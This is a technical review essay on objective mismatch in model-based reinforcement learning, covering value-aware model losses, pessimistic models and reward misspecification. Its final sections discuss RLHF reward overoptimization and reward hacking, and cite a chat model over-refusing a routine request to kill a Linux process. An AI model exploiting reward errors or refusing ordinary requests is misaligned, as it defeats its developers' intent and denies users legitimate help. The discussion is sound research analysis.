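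Guarding against more value functions also weakens the original idea. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function up to a certain size, any difference between the two distributions adds to the loss, so no detail can be left out of the model. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function whose slope stays below a limit, the loss is proportional to the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Wei and colleagues call the two losses equivalent without giving this condition. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for smaller sets, the squared distance gives only an upper bound on the loss.

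Farahmand's 2018 iterative version replaces the worst case with the agent's latest value estimate, so training alternates between the model and the value function. If the loss reaches zero, a Bellman update in the model gives the same result as one in the real environment. Farahmand proved error bounds for this procedure but did not test it.

MuZero, the best-known system of this kind, plans by tree search over hidden states that don't have to correspond to anything in the environment. It trains its model to predict rewards, values and the policy. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi at least as well as its predecessor AlphaZero, and Wei and colleagues add that it beat earlier methods on large image-based tasks.

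In 2020 Grimm and colleagues required a model to give correct Bellman updates for a whole set of policies and value functions. They showed that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as these sets grow, until only the true model remains. With $n$ possible next states, a model has $n-1$ probabilities to get right for each action, and each value function supplies one equation. A single value function therefore leaves many acceptable models, while $n-1$ sufficiently different ones leave only the true model. Model B, for example, would fail if any value function in the set gave G1 and G2 different values. In Grimm and colleagues' tests on two grid-like environments and cartpole, value-equivalent models beat maximum likelihood models of the same restricted form, and the agent did better as the set of value functions grew.

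### Value estimates far from the data

Iterative VAML evaluates the value function at states the model predicts, which may be very different from the states on which the value function was trained. In *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a very wrong prediction can therefore have zero loss, because its meaningless value happens to equal the value of the real next state. They also pointed out that when the value function later changes, the model can get stuck at that prediction or diverge.

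Their remedy, VaGraM (which the survey spells VaGradM), uses the value function only at real next states. It approximates the value near each one by a straight line, so the value error of a deterministic prediction $\hat s$ becomes the gradient of the value function multiplied by the prediction error:

$$\left(\nabla V(s')^{\top}(\hat s-s')\right)^2$$

Errors can still cancel. If the value rises by 3 per unit of one coordinate and by 0.1 per unit of another, a prediction that is 1 too high in the first and 30 too low in the second has no loss. VaGraM therefore penalizes each coordinate separately:

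$$\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial V(s')}{\partial s'_j}\right)^2(\hat s_j-s'_j)^2$$

This is squared error with more weight on the coordinates to which the value is sensitive. The survey's formula omits the square on the derivative, so larger errors would lower the loss wherever a derivative is negative.

On a pendulum task with neural-network models, VAML's loss diverged rapidly, whereas VaGraM and ordinary squared error reached about the same solution. On two MuJoCo robots, VaGraM did about as well as maximum likelihood training when the model was large enough, and better when the model had fewer layers or the researchers added irrelevant state variables. Wei and colleagues report that TOM, which reweights data towards the current policy, later beat VaGraM in all but one of its test environments.

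Policy-aware model learning (PAML), which Abachi proposed in 2020, trains the model to reproduce the policy's gradient instead of its value. In a simple linear control problem, PAML learned more slowly than maximum likelihood training and ended with lower returns, but it did much better than maximum likelihood when the state included irrelevant variables. In MuJoCo, the two methods performed about equally with or without the irrelevant variables.

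### Losses that discourage randomness

Another flaw of value-aware losses is that they can favor a wrong model over the true one when the true one is stochastic, meaning it predicts a range of outcomes instead of one. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and a state worth 0 otherwise, so its average value is 6. A practical loss takes the squared difference between the values of one sampled prediction and one observed outcome. The true model then has an average loss of 48, because independent draws often disagree. A model that always predicts the better state has an average loss of 40, even though it puts the action's value at 10.

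Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that this problem affects all the sampled losses in a family that includes iterative VAML and MuZero's loss. The average sampled loss is the squared value error plus the variance of the model's predicted values, plus a constant for the environment's randomness. Minimizing it can therefore select a model with too little randomness and the wrong value. They call such a loss uncalibrated. To correct it, they draw several predictions from the model, estimate the variance and subtract it. The formula as printed is exact for two predictions but subtracts too much when there are more.

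MuZero's loss has a second flaw, which arises because it also trains the value function. The loss compares the value of a predicted state with the rewards that followed a different, observed state, which pushes the two states' values together even if their true values differ. This happens even with a perfect stochastic model, and subtracting the variance does not fully solve it. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with a standard one.

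A deterministic model can avoid both flaws. In the example, it could predict an intermediate state with a value of exactly 6, if one exists. Voelcker and colleagues proved that a suitable state always exists when the states form a connected space and values and transition probabilities vary continuously. Under these conditions, a model that predicts a single outcome can give correct one-step values even in a random environment, which supports the usual practice of using deterministic models in MuZero-style systems.

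On a thousand small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where transitions were nearly deterministic. On seven simulated humanoid and dog tasks, the correction clearly helped the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid but made less difference on the dog. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog, although the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness in the model makes its errors harder to exploit.

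### Optimism and pessimism

Whether an error in value helps or hurts depends on its direction and on where it occurs. For a new policy $\pi$, let $V$ and $Q$ be its state and action values in the model, and let

$$\delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat M}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}[V(s')]$$

be the model's optimism about an action. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, derived an exact expression for the difference in real return between $\pi$ and another policy $\pi_b$. They worked with costs and took an expert as $\pi_b$. In terms of reward, the formula is

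$$(1-\gamma)\left[J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_b)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_b}}\left[V(s)-Q(s,a)\right]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[\delta(s,a)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_b}}[\delta(s,a)]$$

where $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{\pi_b}$ describe how often each policy visits each state and action in the real environment. The first term is the advantage of $\pi$ over $\pi_b$ according to the model. The second subtracts gains that $\pi$ expects but won't receive. The third adds back the amount by which the model flatters $\pi_b$.

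Wei and colleagues take $\pi_b$ to be the policy that collected the data, and infer from the signs of the formula's terms that the model should be optimistic on the data and pessimistic where the new policy goes. However, the formula holds for every model, and its left side does not depend on the model. So for two fixed policies, any change to the model that raises one term lowers the sum of the others by the same amount. A biased model can help only by leading the agent to a different policy, and the formula does not guarantee that this policy will be better.

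The survey attributes the recipe to Vemula and colleagues' algorithm, LAMPS, but LAMPS fits its model by maximum likelihood. Its innovation is to improve the policy only on states from a supplied set of useful examples, which takes far less computation than full planning. On MuJoCo it outperformed a version of MBPO whose model learned from the same examples. A second algorithm, LAMPS-MM, does train the model on values, but it minimizes the absolute error, which penalizes optimism and pessimism alike. Vemula and colleagues tested it only on small problems, because it requires evaluating the policy accurately in the model. In one of these problems, maximum likelihood favoured a model that was wrong only at the decisive first step, while LAMPS-MM came to favour one that was right at that step and wrong everywhere else.

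Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, did train a pessimistic model. Their method is for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. MNM's optimism can lead an agent to useful new data, but an offline agent has no chance to discover that a promising plan was an illusion. RAMBO first fits the model by maximum likelihood, then alternates between improving the policy and training the model on

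$$\min_{\hat M}\;\lambda J_{\hat M}(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\hat M(s',r\mid s,a)\right]$$

The first term lowers the policy's return in the model, and the second keeps the model faithful to the data. RAMBO simulates the policy and trains the model to make better-than-expected outcomes less likely. When $\lambda$ is small, the likelihood term dominates where there are data, so most of the pessimism applies where there are none. In theory, the policy's return in the worst model within a certain distance of the maximum likelihood model is, with high probability, a lower bound on its real return. RAMBO only approximates the search for that model.

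The table gives total scores on twelve MuJoCo datasets and six datasets from AntMaze, in which a simulated ant must navigate a maze. On each dataset, a score of 100 corresponds to expert performance. COMBO and MOReL are competing model-based methods, and CQL is model-free.

| Method | MuJoCo | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen offline | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| RAMBO without pessimism | 694.4 | 45.8 |
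| COMBO | 769.7 | 137.6 |
| MOReL | 773.0 | 0.0 |
| CQL | 767.4 | 303.6 |

The drop from 826.2 to 694.4 is good evidence that pessimism helps on MuJoCo, although on some datasets RAMBO did best without it. Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings by testing them in the real environment, which a truly offline agent could not do. With settings chosen offline, RAMBO's lead over MOReL shrinks to 12.5 points, well within the variation between runs. On AntMaze, COMBO's total was twice RAMBO's, although Wei and colleagues write that RAMBO significantly outperformed other model-based methods there. RAMBO scored above zero on four of the six AntMaze datasets, while COMBO did so on two.

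### Training the model through the planner

Differentiable planning treats model learning as a two-level problem. At the lower level, a planner finds the best policy or value function for the current model. At the upper level, training adjusts the model so that the planner's result does well in the real environment. Doing this by gradient descent requires computing how a small change in the model would change the planner's result.

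Optimal Model Design (OMD), from Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, shows how. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $w$ those of the value function. The problem is

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{real}}(w^*(\theta)),\qquad w^*(\theta)=\arg\min_w L_{\text{model}}(\theta,w)$$

Both losses are Bellman errors, which measure how far the value estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation. $L_{\text{model}}$ uses the model's rewards and next states, and $L_{\text{real}}$ uses observed ones. Maximizing return directly at the upper level was possible but took more samples. Nikishin and colleagues replaced the choice of the single best action with a smooth version, because a sudden switch between actions has no useful gradient.

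Differentiating through every step of the planner would be expensive. Implicit differentiation needs only the final answer. At $w^*$, the gradient of $L_{\text{model}}$ with respect to $w$ is zero. If $\theta$ changes slightly, $w^*$ must shift by just enough to keep it at zero, which gives

$$\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2L_{\text{model}}}{\partial w^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2L_{\text{model}}}{\partial w\,\partial\theta}$$

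Multiplying this by the gradient of $L_{\text{real}}$ with respect to $w$ gives the model's update. Suppose each set of parameters is a single number and $L_{\text{model}}=(w-2\theta)^2$. Then $w^*=2\theta$, and the formula gives the correct derivative, 2. If $L_{\text{real}}=(w-3)^2$, training moves $\theta$ to 1.5.

The practical version of OMD departs from the theorem by taking only one step towards $w^*$ before each model update and by replacing the inverse matrix with the identity. In the one-number example, using the identity changes the derivative from 2 to 4, so the update is too large but has the right sign. With many parameters, the direction can also be wrong. Nikishin and colleagues nevertheless saw no significant benefit from computing the inverse, perhaps because the value function never gets close enough to $w^*$ for the formula to be accurate.

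They tested OMD on cartpole by shrinking the model's hidden layers from 32 units to as few as one, and separately by adding between 16 and 512 noise variables to the state. OMD held up better than maximum likelihood training in both tests. In one run with a single hidden unit per layer, OMD reached the maximum return of 500 while predicting an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic positions. With such small networks, its predictions had a larger squared error than those of an untrained model. The maximum likelihood model used its limited capacity to track the velocity and reached a much lower return. A version of Grimm and colleagues' method with a fixed set of policies and five random value functions failed as soon as the state contained noise variables.

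Results on half-cheetah were similar, but the maximum likelihood agent in that test was a simplified MBPO without its usual ensemble of models. Like the VaGraM tests, these show an advantage when the model has too little capacity or too much irrelevant input, not in general.

TreeQN (2018) builds a look-ahead search of a few steps into a neural network. It beat the model-free algorithm DQN in all but one of the Atari games tested. DCEM (2020) makes a sampling-based trajectory optimizer differentiable. Wei and colleagues report that it matched Dreamer, a widely used world-model agent, on two MuJoCo tasks with about a tenth of the environment samples.

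### A principle or a restatement of the goal?

Wei and colleagues draw a single principle, value optimization-equivalence, from the four families. Under this principle, designers should train both the model and the policy to maximize expected return in the real environment.

Differentiable planning comes closest to doing this. VAML trains its model to estimate values accurately, and TOM trains its model to be accurate where the current policy goes, but neither trains the model to maximize return. RAMBO even trains its model to reduce the policy's simulated return. VMBPO has one objective for model and policy, but that objective rewards risk-taking. All these methods are meant to increase real return, but so is maximum likelihood training. If the principle is broad enough to cover them all, it mostly restates the goal of reinforcement learning.

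How closely a method follows the principle also doesn't predict whether it works. ALM performed about as well when its model was trained without the value term, and LAMPS improved on its baselines with a maximum likelihood model. The principle is more useful for sorting methods. DAM and MNM correct for the model's errors, whereas VAML and OMD search for a model whose errors do no harm, so they depend on value estimates.

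### Value-aware training and predictive world models

The survey's main example of scale is TD-MPC2, introduced by Hansen and colleagues in 2023. It trains its model to predict values, rewards and its own encodings of future observations, then plans a few steps ahead and uses a learned value function to estimate the return after that. With one set of hyperparameters, it substantially outperformed earlier methods, including Dreamer-v3, across 104 continuous control tasks. When models were trained on 80 tasks at once, larger ones got higher returns, and fine-tuning on new tasks gave almost twice the performance of training from scratch. But TD-MPC2 and Dreamer-v3 also differ in architecture and planning, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of predicting values.

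Dreamer-style models learn partly by reconstructing images. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that this violates the value-aware principle whenever images contain a lot of detail unrelated to reward. But designers can avoid reconstruction without training on values alone. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, adds a loss that keeps its predicted hidden states consistent with encodings of the observations that followed. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) uses a similar loss in a world model that does not reconstruct images.

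Two recent experiments suggest that predicting states helps even when the aim is to get values right. In *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), a robotics study, a world model ranked situations less accurately when it predicted only value (rank correlation 0.73) than when it also predicted future states (0.80), though the value-only version took less than half the time to run. This experiment tested a value predictor, not a value-equivalent dynamics model used for planning. More directly, Voelcker and colleagues found in 2025 that iterative VAML was stable with a modern latent model, contrary to earlier reports. However, it made little progress on the humanoid tasks until they added a loss for predicting the next encoding. With that loss, it matched or beat the MuZero-style loss.

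The combination can cause a conflict in random environments. A deterministic model minimizes the squared error in the next encoding by predicting the average of the possible encodings. The value of that average generally equals the average of their values only if the value function is a linear function of the encoding plus a constant. A stochastic model can avoid this conflict by representing the outcomes separately, but its value-aware loss then needs the variance correction.

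## What the remedies imply when the reward is wrong

Objective mismatch is a gap between the dynamics model's training objective and the goal of earning return. A misspecified reward creates another gap, between the reward function and what people want. Wei and colleagues assume that the reward is known and correct, so the remedies in their survey address only objective mismatch. Solving it does not correct a wrong reward and may make an agent better at pursuing one. This last point is an inference that neither the survey nor the experiments it covers tested.

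The earlier choice between staying and going shows how this could happen. Suppose the designers gave G2 a value of 3, but it does harm they have not noticed, and they would value it at −3 if they knew. By their real preferences, going is worth 0.45 × 3 − 0.45 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = −2.0. As before, an agent with Model B goes and an agent with Model A stays. Switching from A to B therefore raises the specified return from 0 to 0.7 but lowers the return under the designers' real preferences from 0 to −2.0. Model A led to the better outcome only because its error happened to offset the error in the reward. If G2 had been better than the designers thought, staying would have forgone more value than they knew.

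Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, derived a bound that keeps the two gaps apart. It compares the best policy for the true reward and dynamics with the best policy for a wrong reward and a wrong model. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the average size of the reward error and $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ the average KL divergence between true and modelled transitions, both over the states and actions that the truly best policy visits. If the other policy visits none of them more than $C$ times as often, it loses at most

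$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon_\pi+(C+1)\left(\epsilon_R+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\epsilon_{\hat M}}\right)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how much worse the truly best policy's actions look under the wrong reward and model. A perfect model removes the last term but does not change the reward term. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $C=1$, an average reward error of 0.1 contributes up to 20, in an environment where return might never exceed 100. Wei notes that the bound can be too pessimistic because errors in the reward and the model may cancel, as they did for Model A.

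The paper's main subject is active inference, whose agents minimize expected free energy instead of maximizing reward alone. In effect, they maximize the reward plus $1/\beta$ times the information they expect to gain, where $\beta$ sets the strength of their preferences. With a suitable $\beta$, this approximates the best policy for an agent that cannot observe the full state. If $\beta$ is too low, the agent may keep gathering information and neglect its task. To specify the objective, the designer must therefore rank outcomes correctly and also decide how much they are worth relative to information. The right weight depends on the environment.

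### Why a wrong reward may be harder to find

In the survey's Broader Impact statement, Wei and colleagues write that many of the important effects of automated decision-making stem from misspecified rewards and training environments. They acknowledge that they have focused on correct ones, and say that identifying and debugging misspecification in decision-aware agents is "likely harder than traditional RL agents". They give no experiment or argument for this in the statement, but the survey's discussion of identifiability and transparency suggests why it might be true. They regard better theory and test suites as a first step towards the transparency needed to reduce harm.

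A separate dynamics model normally helps with debugging because designers can inspect what the agent expects to happen. If they trained the model to predict, any wrong prediction is a fault. In a decision-aware model, the same error may be harmless or an intended effect of training, as with MNM's optimism. Different models can lead to the same best policy, so training for return does not identify the true dynamics. Designers who see strange behaviour therefore find it harder to tell whether the reward or the model caused it.

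The difficulty continues after the designers find the fault in the reward. Suppose they discover the harm at G2, change G2's value to −3 and let the agent plan again with its existing model.

| | Value of going when G2 is worth 3 | Choice | Value of going when G2 is worth −3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.7 | go | −2.0 | stay |
| Model A | −0.68 | stay | −3.2 | stay |
| Model B | 0.7 | go | 0.40 | go |

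Model B gives G2 a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.45. This error did no harm while G1 and G2 had the same value, but now it leads to the wrong decision. The agent still goes after the designers have corrected the reward, so they might wrongly conclude that the new reward is faulty too. Retraining would help, because with the new values the squared value error is 5.76 for Model B and 1.44 for Model A, so a value-aware loss would now favour A. The risk comes from reusing the old model, although planning for new goals without relearning the environment is one of the usual reasons for having a model.

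Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, describe the same problem in medicine. A hospital might train a model of cancer treatment with a reward that puts the drug's efficacy first. In palliative care, where avoiding side effects matters more, the disease behaves the same way but the reward is different. A model trained for return under the first reward can overfit to it and recommend treatment that scores poorly under the second.

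Wei and colleagues warn that correcting the model by hand in some states but not others may destroy its value equivalence. For example, a third model might assign a crash the same probability as Model A, 0.16, and also wrongly predict what happens after G1 and G2, so that each appears to be worth 4.64 instead of 3. Under the original reward, the two errors cancel and going is worth 0.7, the correct value. If an engineer corrects only the transitions after G1 and G2, the model becomes Model A, and the agent stays when it should go.

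The warning does not apply to every value-equivalent model. If each Bellman update is correct for the true value function, replacing one state's transitions with the true ones leaves that update correct. This replacement causes problems when errors in different states offset one another, which can happen when a model is trained only on the final decision.

### Whether the model should match reality

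Nikishin and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method, OMD, cannot identify the true model. A model with limited capacity may be unable to represent the true dynamics but able to represent other dynamics with the same optimal values. In their two-state example, the model OMD learned had deterministic transitions and differed greatly from the true one, but its optimal values were the same. The survey sums up their position by calling non-identifiability likely a blessing, because some equivalent models are probably easier to learn than the true one.

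Ran Wei, the survey's first author, had reached a more cautious conclusion in work on learning from demonstrations. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound on the gap between a learner and an expert in which the model's error is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and concludes that a small dynamics error is essential. The survey cites this work when it says that a very inaccurate model can lose the robustness that value-aware training provides. But an upper bound cannot show that accuracy is necessary, and Model B works under the original reward without being accurate.

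The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sharma and colleagues point out that having many equivalent models is convenient if the only criterion is return under one fixed reward. When the reward may change, some of those models are much safer than others, but the training objective does not distinguish between them.

One remedy is to add a loss for predicting states or rewards, which encourages the model to be accurate. The modeller must then decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to value equivalence, and a small model may again use its capacity on irrelevant detail. A prediction loss also does not guarantee that the model will work with other rewards. Sharma and colleagues report that an earlier method, which maximized likelihood while requiring a high return, failed to generalize to rewards very different from the one in training.

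Training on many tasks is the other remedy, because each new value function rules out more of the wrong models. In the example, only the true model gives going the right value under both the original and the revised reward. In practice, multi-task training does not always yield the true model. The survey cites a 2017 study by Karkus and colleagues in which it produced planners that transferred well, but whose models were still "wrong yet useful".

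Sharma and colleagues turned this remedy into an algorithm. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known parts, such as efficacy and side effects, with weights $w$. Their method chooses the model parameters $\theta$ by

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P(w)}\left[J_w(\theta)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\bar w}(\theta)\ge\delta$$

where $J_w(\theta)$ is the real return, under weights $w$, of the policy planned with the model. (The paper prints a minimum, but the text makes clear that it means a maximum.) The constraint preserves performance on the training reward $\bar w$, and the average selects, among the models that satisfy it, one that also works for other weights. On a synthetic problem, a cancer simulator and real data on low blood pressure, the resulting models did better on new rewards than either maximum likelihood models or models trained for a single reward.

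The method requires an accurate simulator during training and a range of plausible weights from an expert. The range is easy to supply when people already know what they are trading off. The range does not protect against a harm that nobody thought to include, as with G2, because no choice of weights would then distinguish G2 from G1.

### Inferring a reward and an expert's beliefs together

Designers who cannot write down a reward can try to infer it from an expert's behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. When the learner has only recorded data, the usual method fits a dynamics model first and then looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations. Wei, Zeng and colleagues instead infer the reward together with the expert's own beliefs about the dynamics, by maximizing

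$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\log\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\right]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the policy that would maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness if the inferred reward and beliefs were correct. The first term measures how well the inferred reward and beliefs explain the expert's actions, and the second measures how well the beliefs fit the observed transitions. The weight $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the researchers assume the expert's beliefs are.

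Without the second term, a high reward and optimistic beliefs can explain the same data equally well. In the example, one expert who goes may know the true probabilities and expect 0.7. Another may think a crash is impossible, expect 3 from the outcome, and assign a reward of −2.3 to the act of going. Both value going at 0.7, so they behave identically. Wei, Zeng and colleagues proved that any change in the assumed dynamics can be offset by a change in the reward that keeps the values and the policy the same.

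A large $\lambda$ reduces the ambiguity by assuming that the expert understands the environment, and it also makes the method robust. If the model is accurate on the expert's data, the objective reduces approximately to raising the reward of the expert's real trajectories while lowering the learner's return in the model. The model becomes pessimistic where data are missing, as in RAMBO. But if the expert holds false beliefs and $\lambda$ is large, the inferred reward can include the effects of those beliefs.

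The researchers illustrated this on a five-by-five grid, using 100 demonstrations of an expert travelling from the lower left corner to the upper right. The true reward, written as a probability of being the target, was 1 in the goal corner and 0 elsewhere. All the methods gave that corner the highest reward. With $\lambda=0.001$, its probability was only 0.21, and two cells nearer the start than the goal received more than 0.1 each. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\lambda=10$, it was 0.43 and 0.41, and most of the remaining probability went to cells next to the goal. The usual two-stage method gave the corner 0.36. The models with low $\lambda$ also allowed many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, which is the false optimism the theory predicts.

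They then tested two versions of the method on three simulated MuJoCo robots, with ten expert trajectories and three datasets for each robot. The new algorithms did best in six of the nine settings and came very close in two more. The exception was a half-cheetah dataset with little expert-like data, where they suggest the method was too pessimistic. The version that solves the problem more exactly usually scored higher but was less stable in training. They took the competing methods' scores from an earlier paper.

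These scores measure how well the agent performs the task, not whether it recovered the expert's reward. Only the grid tests the reward itself, and even the best setting there put less than half the probability on the goal. A reward good enough for imitation may also fail under different dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of methods, a learned reward can give the wrong policy when the dynamics change even slightly.

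### When the learned part is the reward

The term objective mismatch has since spread to language models. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses to the same prompt and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The standard loss for a pair is $\log(1+e^{r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}})$, which falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected response's. (The paper prints this formula with the two scores swapped.) Developers then train the language model, which acts as the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

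Lambert and Calandra locate the mismatch in three links:

- **Reward model and policy.** The policy can exploit errors in the reward model, and developers who search for training runs with steadily rising reward make this more likely. They expect progress to be easiest here.
- **Reward model and evaluation.** Developers select reward models for agreement with held-out human choices, which in practice often peaks at 60 to 75 per cent. That agreement may not reflect what users later need.
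- **Policy and evaluation.** Reward can rise during training while performance on other tests does not. This link contributes least to the problem but shows it most clearly.

One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, treating a routine computing question as a request to harm something.

RLHF resembles model-based reinforcement learning in that a policy exploits errors in a learned model. In model-based reinforcement learning, that model predicts the dynamics, and the environment supplies a reward that researchers treat as true. RLHF instead learns the reward, and the dynamics hardly matter because the policy produces one response and receives one score. Objective mismatch in RLHF is therefore largely the problem of a misspecified reward. Lambert and Calandra acknowledge that, for this reason, many of the earlier remedies will not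 carry over directly. OMD, for example, adjusts its model using rewards observed in the real environment, and RLHF has no equivalent for a response that no person has judged. Lambert and Calandra add that the deeper cause may be the lack of any formal objective for human preferences.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is close to a test of whether a unified objective solves this problem. It trains the policy on the human comparisons without a separate reward model, which removes much of the gap between reward model and policy. Lambert and Calandra expected the problems of data and evaluation to remain. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues later found the same overoptimization in DPO as in RLHF, where further training raises the measured reward while the true reward falls. This sometimes happened before training had gone through the data once.

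The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained policies against imitations of it. When a system picks the highest-scoring of several responses, the gold reward roughly follows

$$R_{\text{gold}}=d_0+d_1\sqrt{K}-d_2K$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence from the original policy and the other symbols are fitted constants. The gold reward peaks at $K=(d_1/2d_2)^2$ and returns to its starting level at four times that divergence. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls the relation a theorem, but it is a curve fitted to experiments, and the gold model is itself only a stand-in for people. Nor does it tell developers how much more preference data would postpone the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work had found no explicit law for the amount of data.

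Overoptimization remains a problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it across RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished responses, and in models of different sizes. *PIRA* (2025) describes two main defences. The first is to keep the policy close to the preference data, which limits the damage but often leaves some of the model's ability unused. The second is to make the reward model more robust, for instance by averaging several reward models or estimating their uncertainty, but this is often complicated in practice.

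A newer approach resembles the methods that fit a dynamics model to the current policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The paper proposes adapting the reward model to the policy's changing internal activity, so that the policy cannot keep exploiting a fixed pattern. That activity may reveal that the policy's responses now differ from those the reward model was trained on, but it contains no new information about what people want. A model-based agent can correct its dynamics model by acting in the environment. The closest equivalent in RLHF is to collect new human judgements of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them.
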